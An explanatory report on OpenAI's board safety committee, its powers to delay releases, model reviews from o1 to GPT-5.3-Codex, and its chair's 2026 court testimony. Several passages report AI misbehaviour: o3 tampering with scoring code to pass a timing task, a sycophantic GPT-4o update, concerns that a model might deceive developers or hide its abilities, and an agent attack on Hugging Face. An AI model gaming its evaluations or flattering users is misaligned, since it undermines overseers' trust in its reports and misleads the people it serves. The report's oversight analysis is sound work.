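# Has OpenAI's safety committee used its power to delay model releases?

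## The committee's creation and powers, May 2024 to October 2025

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified under oath in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay in a model's release. As far as is publicly known, he did not name the models.

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board and had four members in late 2025. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can hold a release back.

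OpenAI's staff, not the committee, test its models. A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the results, and the chief executive or a designee makes the first decision on whether to release a model. It is less clear what the committee can do when it disagrees, because OpenAI, two state attorneys general and Kolter have described its power differently.

### From advice to a power of delay

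The board formed the committee on May 28, 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, had both left that month, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the newsletter Obsolete later recounted. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would have four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), and five senior staff members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness for severe risks. Six of the nine members, Altman and the five staff members, therefore worked for the company whose safety decisions they were to examine. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

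This first committee could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. It was to begin with a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. The full board would then consider the committee's recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted.

That update, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), came on September 16, 2024, and changed the committee's membership and powers. Kolter, who directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the five staff members were no longer listed. OpenAI now called the committee an independent oversight committee of the board. The announcement gave no reason for Altman's departure, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked about it seven months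 later. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. This is a plausible inference, since the chief executive makes the decisions the committee reviews.

Under the new arrangement, management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, as it had already done for the model o1. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a February 2025 progress report for the Paris AI summit, describes the authority to delay as the committee's, without mentioning the full board. OpenAI may have left the board out only for brevity,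 but the difference would matter if the committee and the rest of the board ever disagreed.

### The path of a release decision

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for measuring severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in the first version, in December 2023, to bring together expertise from across the company for management and the board. OpenAI published a second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on April 15, 2025, with more detail on who makes which decisions.

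The framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development.

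Before a covered release, staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as trials with human experts.

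If a model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's post about the revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the same arrangement. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the appendix says the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members,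 who serve one-year terms. The framework names none of them, though a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years.

On paper, the committee reviews decisions after management makes them. Appendix B of the framework gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and require reports and information from management. Under the next sentence, "the Board may reverse a decision" or order a revised course of action. The framework defines "the Board" as OpenAI's board of directors, so, read literally, the power to overrule management belongs to the full board rather than the committee. The appendix does not make the committee's review a condition of release. If no one on the board intervenes, the CEO's decision stands.

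The committee's right to demand information may give it more power than it seems to, because the committee can put off finishing a review while it waits for answers. Kolter described delays of this sort in his testimony. But the framework does not require management to hold a model back during the wait, so whether a delayed review also delays a release depends on a practice that the framework does not specify.

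The public sees the outcome of this process in the system card, a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with the model. For major deployments, the framework commits OpenAI to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. These required disclosures do not include the committee's review. OpenAI also decides which releases warrant a card. It issued none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

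The committee seems to have less say over the rules than OpenAI first announced. In September 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety and security framework, with defined success criteria for launches, that the committee would approve. Under the April 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and management decides. OpenAI may have had a different document in mind in 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. Material changes to that document go to the committee "for oversight", a weaker term than approval, and it still refers readers to Appendix B for the governance of deployments.

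### The 2025 agreements and what they would mean in a dispute

The strongest statement of the committee's power came out of a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. In late October 2025, each agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

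The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, covers the committee in paragraphs 8 to 11. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. This makes the power much broader, because the Preparedness Framework has thresholds for only three kinds of catastrophe. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*, quoted Kolter on a much wider set of concerns, including the effects of chatbot conversations on people's mental health. As worded, the memorandum would let the committee halt a model over such a concern even if the model had passed every test in the framework.

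Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit, with the powers that the nonprofit's board granted it by unanimous written consent on September 15, 2024, the day before the public announcement. It also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice". "Effective" could mean that the company releases nothing without the committee's consent, or only that an objection from the committee is enough in practice to stop a release. On either reading, if this was already the practice in October 2025, the committee had more power in practice than under the April 2025 framework, in which the CEO decides and the committee may review.

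Delaware's terms also give the committee the power to require mitigations, up to halting a release, even where thresholds would permit the release. Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced these terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under them, the committee would stay with the nonprofit and oversee safety practices in model development and deployment. Her announcement does not mention an approval right.

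Both states also obtained a rule that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. California's version puts the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation and also applies it to decisions by the committee's members. A director could not oppose a delay by citing lost revenue, but could still argue that releasing the model sooner would benefit humanity. Neither state's terms extend the rule to executives as such, although under the framework the CEO or a designee makes the first decision on a release.

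Under the September 2024 wording, the committee acts "along with the full board". This could mean either that the committee and the board each hold the power to delay a release, or that the committee needs the board's support. In the second case, if management wanted to release a model in a week and the committee wanted another month of tests, management could avoid the delay by persuading the other directors. The April 2025 framework supports this second interpretation, since only "the Board" may reverse a decision.

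Under the California memorandum, the committee can delay a release by requiring tests, without anyone else's vote. If the company released the model anyway, it would presumably breach its promised contract with the nonprofit, and the Attorney General could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit's board could also remove the company's directors, though that would be a drastic response to a dispute over a month of testing.

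Kolter described the committee's power in milder terms. Days after the agreements, he told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Management can refuse a request, and on that wording alone the committee would then have to go to the full board or use its authority to require mitigations. But the wording is weak evidence that the committee can only ask, because Kolter was giving an example in an interview and people who can give an order often ask first. He also said that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had, which fits the phrase "has and will continue to have" in paragraph 11. The memorandum is the better guide to the committee's powers, though "request" may describe how it usually seeks a delay.

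Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments "could be a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but could also have little effect in practice. He was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Staff would matter because, under the September 2024 arrangement, the committee is briefed on safety evaluations by the management it oversees. In the same article, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

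## Reviews of releases from o1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, September 2024 to February 2026

Kolter would not discuss individual decisions in 2025, so evidence of the committee's influence must come mostly from what OpenAI published about each release. The only known committee review from this period was of o1, in September 2024. For most later models, OpenAI credited the risk assessment to the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body. "None known" below means only that there is no known public statement.

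| Release | Date | OpenAI's account of the safety decision | Committee's part | Safety delay announced before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | Safety Advisory Group rated it medium risk | Reviewed launch criteria and test results | None known |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | Safety Advisory Group rated it medium risk | None known | None known |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group rated it medium risk | None known | None known |
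| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it for sycophancy | None known | None known |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group found it below the High threshold | None known | None known |
| Open-weight model | August 2025 | Altman wanted more tests of high-risk areas | None known | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution | None known | None known |
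| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity; Safety Advisory Group judged that it lacked long-range autonomy | None known | None known |

### The review of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI (2024) reported in the models' system card that the Safety Advisory Group had rated both models medium risk overall. Medium was the highest rating at which the Preparedness Framework of the time allowed a release. The card does not mention the safety committee.

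Four days later, when OpenAI announced the committee's new powers, it reported that the committee had reviewed o1's safety evaluation results and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. The o1 system card does not mention the committee, so the committee may also have reviewed later models whose cards don't mention it.

OpenAI wrote that the committee "reviewed" these things, not that it approved the launch. It did not date the review or report any request for changes. The committee also had no power to refuse the launch, because it received its present powers three days after o1-preview came out. According to the same announcement, the board also reviewed o1's safety assessment. The episode is good evidence that the committee saw test results for an important model, but it does not show whether the committee would use a power to delay a release.

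Some outside test results came in very late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received an early version of o1-preview on August 26 and a later one on September 3, and stopped testing on September 9, three days before the release. According to OpenAI, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities, partly because small improvements to the software around them had raised their performance substantially.

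OpenAI ran its own tests for catastrophic risks on a near-final version of o1-preview. The final version solved 43 percent of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, compared with 26.7 percent for the near-final version. On professional-level challenges, it solved 7.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent. OpenAI judged that neither version reached medium risk in cybersecurity, but anyone who saw only the earlier results would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

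OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5. Outside testing of this model began in October, so the September review cannot have covered it. In the December system card, OpenAI (2024) again reported a medium rating from the Safety Advisory Group. Outside testers and the staff who tested for catastrophic risks had again worked on a near-final version. OpenAI considered the later changes incremental, mainly better handling of formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. But it ran its standard safety evaluations, such as tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, on the release version.

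The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the card described a model substantially worse than the one OpenAI had released. He was responding to Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who had explained that the catastrophic-risk tests used an earlier version that followed instructions less well, and that they were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to measure its abilities strictly. That defense works only if the released model stays well below the danger threshold. A committee briefed on the near-final version would have had to rely on management's judgment that the remaining changes did not matter.

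It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the December release. In its February 2025 progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases", but did not name any release the committee had overseen.

### What counts as a major release

Neither that report nor the September 2024 announcement defines a major release. The definition matters because the committee can hardly delay a model that management never brings to it.

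GPT-4.5, released on February 27, 2025, may or may not count as a "major" release. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest model yet but "not a frontier model", because it did worse than o1 and other recent systems on most tests for catastrophic risks. The Safety Advisory Group still assessed it and rated it medium risk. If "major" refers to size or to a place in the main GPT series, the committee should have received a briefing. If it refers to new dangerous abilities, management could have argued that no briefing was necessary.

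OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 more lightly than o1 in some respects. It reused two sets of prompts from attacks on earlier models, chosen to be hard, instead of recruiting people to attack the new model. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51 percent of one set and 46 percent of the other. GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general-purpose model, did slightly worse on both. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and to some of OpenAI's internal results.

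The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case. It was a new version of a model already in use, and it proved sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it after release and, according to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) for the version that stayed in service. OpenAI wrote that changing the prompt was easy but had less effect than changing the model's training.

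OpenAI's later work suggests how a model could be tested for sycophancy before release. For GPT-5, staff collected conversations resembling real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the scores as a training signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI said that emotional dependency and mental distress were harder to measure, and that it was still developing evaluations for them.

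There is no public sign that the committee saw the GPT-4o update before its release. The update was nominally a routine change to an existing model, but its effect on users made it a significant release, since a change to a widely used model can reach more people than the launch of a specialized one. The Preparedness Framework would not have brought the update's sycophancy to the committee's attention, because sycophancy is not one of the framework's tracked categories.

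The committee may have learned of the problem afterwards, since OpenAI had promised it regular reports on post-release monitoring. Those reports could help it prevent similar problems, but it could not delay an update that users already had. A committee that reviews only named new models can therefore miss important changes made between those releases.

### Shorter safety tests and the release of o3

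On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributed the newspaper's report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and other groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models, with fewer resources and less thorough procedures than before. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized the change as a cut from months to days.

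City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week for safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the practice "reckless", and some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which describes the company's procedures, but did not address how long testers had for any particular model. The framework relies first on automated evaluations, so a short testing period can be consistent with it. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it had been hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had followed through.

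The access periods OpenAI published for METR support part of the Financial Times account. METR had 14 days in total with the o1-preview models, seven with GPT-4.5, and 15 with o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini. All are far below six months. But they show no steady decline after the committee's creation, and the 15 days for o3 are more than the "less than a week" that some testers described. METR is only one outside group, and its access is weak evidence of how long OpenAI's own staff had.

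Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* treated the newspaper's report as support for Jan Leike's complaint of May 2024. If the report was accurate, the longer testing periods of 2023 had not returned during the committee's first ten months. The committee may have accepted the shorter periods as sufficient, or may not have known about them, since it depends on management for its briefings. It had the right to demand information, so it could have asked how long testers had worked and what they had been unable to finish.

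OpenAI released o3 on April 16, the day after it published the new framework. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found the model below the High threshold in all three tracked categories, so the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. The card included four kinds of biological test, so the complaint about biological weapons could be that the tests were too shallow, but not that there were none. OpenAI also wrote that, on several biology tests, its models appeared to be "on the cusp" of the High threshold.

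METR found that o3 cheated in about 1 percent of task attempts. On a task that asked it to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the function that measured time. METR noticed no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its tests would not necessarily detect this. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. If these results worried the safety committee, it could reasonably have asked for more tests before release, but there is no public record of whether it did.

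### The open-weight model and GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI publicly delayed an open-weight model for safety testing. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A developer can withdraw or modify a model that it runs itself, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, so review before release matters more for open-weight models.

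The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported on July 12 that Altman had postponed the model's launch, planned for the following week. He wrote that the team needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the project, said the reason was that "this one can't be deprecated". The launch had already been postponed once, in June. Several headlines in the OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describe the model as delayed "again".

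OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss in early August, so the July postponement lasted about three weeks. The public evidence suggests that management made the decision to delay, because Altman announced it and attributed the need for more time to OpenAI's own team. But a chief executive could announce a delay in the same way after the committee had asked for one, formally or informally. The model could be one of those Kolter referred to in his later testimony, though no public evidence connects it with the committee.

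GPT-5 followed on August 7. OpenAI treated the model's reasoning version as High in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called this a precaution, mainly to prepare for more capable updates. It had done the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

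In the introduction to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of leadership's decisions on safeguards. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 as High, a rating that requires safeguards, so the committee clearly had to oversee the release. OpenAI's description of the decision uses only "we" and doesn't specify who made it or whether the committee discussed it before launch.

Outside testing of GPT-5 was more extensive than readers of the Financial Times report might have expected. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on it, or about 12 hours each on average. A separate Microsoft team ran almost a million adversarial conversations over several weeks. Two other groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. They reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI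 considered notable. OpenAI made some fixes before launch and planned further work on other risks.

Microsoft's team judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in most areas, but found that it could respond better to some people who appeared to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had found the same in tests of its earlier models. It launched GPT-5 with this weakness. A few months later, Kolter named effects on mental health among the committee's concerns, but it is not known whether the committee discussed these effects before the launch.

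### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Altman described it as the first model to reach High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore treated it as capable enough to contribute to significant cyber harm.

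The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or concealing its abilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI broke the law as well as its own policy, and could face millions of dollars in fines.

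OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the framework requires the additional safeguards only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's "full testing and governance process" and had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, "including from our Safety Advisory Group".

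The Midas Project replied that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had been cautiously optimistic about the committee's new powers a few months earlier, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

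AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 framework, supports part of the Midas Project's case. It identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which makes the High cyber rating important. But OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree over whether autonomy is also a condition. The timing weakens OpenAI's position, because it published its clarification with the model whose release depended on it. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

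The California memorandum let the committee go beyond the framework's requirements. The committee could therefore have asked for the misalignment safeguards because OpenAI had no reliable test for autonomy, without settling what the framework meant. The spokesperson's "governance process" may have included a committee review, but the spokesperson named only the Safety Advisory Group, a natural choice in a dispute about test results because the group's job is to assess them. It is therefore unknown whether the committee considered the missing safeguards before the release and, if so, why it let the launch go ahead.

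## The chair's testimony on delays and what outsiders can check

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release. Six months later he gave a number in court, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. In that federal lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, argued that the organization had betrayed its charitable mission.

### Two formal requests and "many other" delays

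Kolter testified on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, later quoted the transcript. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also asked "many other times" for information or data before its final review, and this "wound up actually causing a delay". He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

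*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's live coverage, reported the same two requests under a headline that the committee had "formally delayed" releases. That is slightly stronger than Kolter's own words, which described only requests for delays. But OpenAI very likely agreed to both, since Kolter said that the committee's questions had delayed models "as well" and that nobody had resisted.

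Kolter's account of the informal delays implies that management often waits for the committee's review, although the Preparedness Framework does not require it to. This is consistent with the approval right in the California memorandum. His account also suggests that the committee has more influence than the two formal requests show, though some of the informal delays may have lasted only a day or two.

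The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may respect the committee's judgment or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The testimony describes no case in which management refused a delay the committee wanted, so it doesn't show who would prevail in a dispute.

Kolter had some reason to present the committee as active, because he was describing his own work and Musk's lawyers were attacking OpenAI's safety record. One of them, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct if Molo proved it. GPT-4 Turbo came out in 2023, before the committee existed, so evidence of an active committee would have helped OpenAI show that its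 oversight had improved.

Still, Kolter spoke under oath about events he knew firsthand, and he gave a specific number that the committee's records could disprove. His testimony is good evidence that the committee made two formal requests, but much weaker evidence that the requests mattered, because the published accounts give no model, date, length or reason for either delay. Not For Private Gain, which had read the transcript, wrote that "we lack details about when and why" the committee used its powers.

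The trial was a poor place to get those details. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors believed Kolter about the delays.

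### Why the requests cannot be matched to particular models

The committee received its power to delay releases in September 2024, so it probably made both requests in the 20 months before Kolter testified. That rules out the delays OpenAI announced from June 2026 onward. Kolter's refusal to answer in November 2025 does not narrow the period further, because he could have cited confidentiality whether or not the committee had already made a request.

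Linking one of the two requests to the open-weight model that Altman postponed in July 2025 would be a guess, even though that model is the most obvious match. The committee could have delayed a model without any public postponement. For example, if OpenAI planned to release a model on March 1, told nobody outside the company, and moved the launch to March 15 because the committee wanted another test, outsiders would see only a launch on March 15. Kolter's reference to "many other times" makes the match even less certain.

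Outsiders also can't calculate how often the committee asks for a delay, because OpenAI has not published the number of reviews. If the committee had reviewed ten releases by May 2026, and its two formal requests concerned different models, it asked for a delay in one review out of five. If it had reviewed forty, including updates and smaller models, the rate would be one in twenty. Both requests could also have concerned the same model.

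### Records that could settle the matter

Several records could fill these gaps, but most of them are not public.

| Record | What it could show | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Board consent of September 15, 2024 | The committee's exact powers | The nonprofit's board; the California memorandum quotes part of it |
| Contract between the nonprofit and the company | What the approval right covers and how it works | Both parties; they must give it to the California Attorney General |
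| Committee minutes and messages to management | Which models the committee delayed, when and why | The committee and, presumably, some of OpenAI's managers and lawyers |
| Meetings with the attorneys general | Whatever state officials ask and OpenAI answers | State officials and OpenAI |
| Annual report on the mission | Whatever the company includes | The public |

The consent and the contract would clarify the committee's powers, but outsiders would need minutes or similar records to learn how it has used them. State officials are the outsiders best placed to find out. The memorandum requires OpenAI to promptly give the California Attorney General the contract and any material amendments, and to notify him in advance of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission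 & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year.

The memorandum does not require similar meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, although the same directors could sit on both committees. State officials can still ask about delays, and they may already know which models were involved. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings happen or what participants discuss.

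A later dispute suggests that even a regulator may struggle to get answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants in a lawsuit over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are one side's allegations, and they concern security incidents rather than release decisions. But if they are accurate, the state's right to ask questions is less useful than it appears in the memorandum.

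Journalists have had little more success. In September 2026, TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents, but OpenAI did not respond. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents either.

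Outside testers may soon know more about OpenAI's models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their findings could help an outsider judge whether the committee should have asked for a delay, but the outsider would still need the committee's records to learn whether it asked for one.

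The committee has good reasons to deliberate in private. Explaining a delay could point attackers to an unfixed weakness. Staff may be franker about a model's problems if they do not expect to read their words in the press. Release plans are also commercially sensitive, especially for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But these reasons apply mostly to discussions before a release, and they are much weaker arguments against publishing a yearly count of reviews, formal requests and resulting delays. Kolter gave part of that count in open court, with no known harm to OpenAI.

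### Staff and independence

The Not For Private Gain coalition published its assessment of the restructuring in September 2026. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI wrote it. The coalition considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, so it had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.

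It nevertheless rated OpenAI "compliant" with the clause that lets the committee halt releases, and called the committee's use of its powers "encouraging". The rating adds little independent confirmation because the evidence for it is Kolter's testimony. The clause also doesn't require the committee to act, so OpenAI could have complied even if the committee had never delayed anything. The coalition could say only "presumed compliant" about the contractual approval right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the contract.

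The coalition was more critical of the committee's resources. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and rated the clause on resources "potentially noncompliant". Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field, he listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. The committee's members are part-time directors who, without staff of their own, depend on the company for tests and briefings.

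That dependence may help explain why, by Kolter's account, the committee caused more delays by asking questions than by formal request. This method works only if the members know what to ask, and they could easily miss a problem that management had not noticed or had left out of a briefing.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year review by critics of the restructuring, says that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Kolter had named that team in court two months earlier. Other employees may have taken over its work. Kolter said this had happened with some of the research of two teams that OpenAI dissolved earlier.

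Other evidence from the trial supports the concern about staffing. Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before. Molo said in his closing argument that these employees worked mainly on grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so his answer is not a denial that the nonprofit oversees safety. Company employees may also help the committee without any public announcement.

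Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit reasonable services and resources free of charge, including access to employees and AI models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore insist on a dedicated staff for the committee, but most of its members also sit on the company's board.

When Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment, all of the nonprofit's ten directors but Kolter were also directors of the company. The coalition counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Adam D'Angelo, a member of the committee since 2024, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform Poe. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to guard against such conflicts, but outsiders cannot see how directors apply it.

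Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI at the trial, examined the 100 largest US charities and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries. He said that in most cases he examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has, Piedmont Exedra reported. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that OpenAI's nonprofit lacks formal power. It is less helpful on the overlap between the boards, because strong formal control is little check on the business if the people who hold it also share responsibility for the business.

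### The duties due in October 2026

The memorandum gave OpenAI one year to ensure that two nonprofit directors, the committee's chair and one other, did not also sit on the company's board. It also required the company to report publicly on progress toward its mission at least once a year. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) came out on October 28, 2025, so the board change and the first report were both due around late October 2026.

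OpenAI met the first on September 9, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

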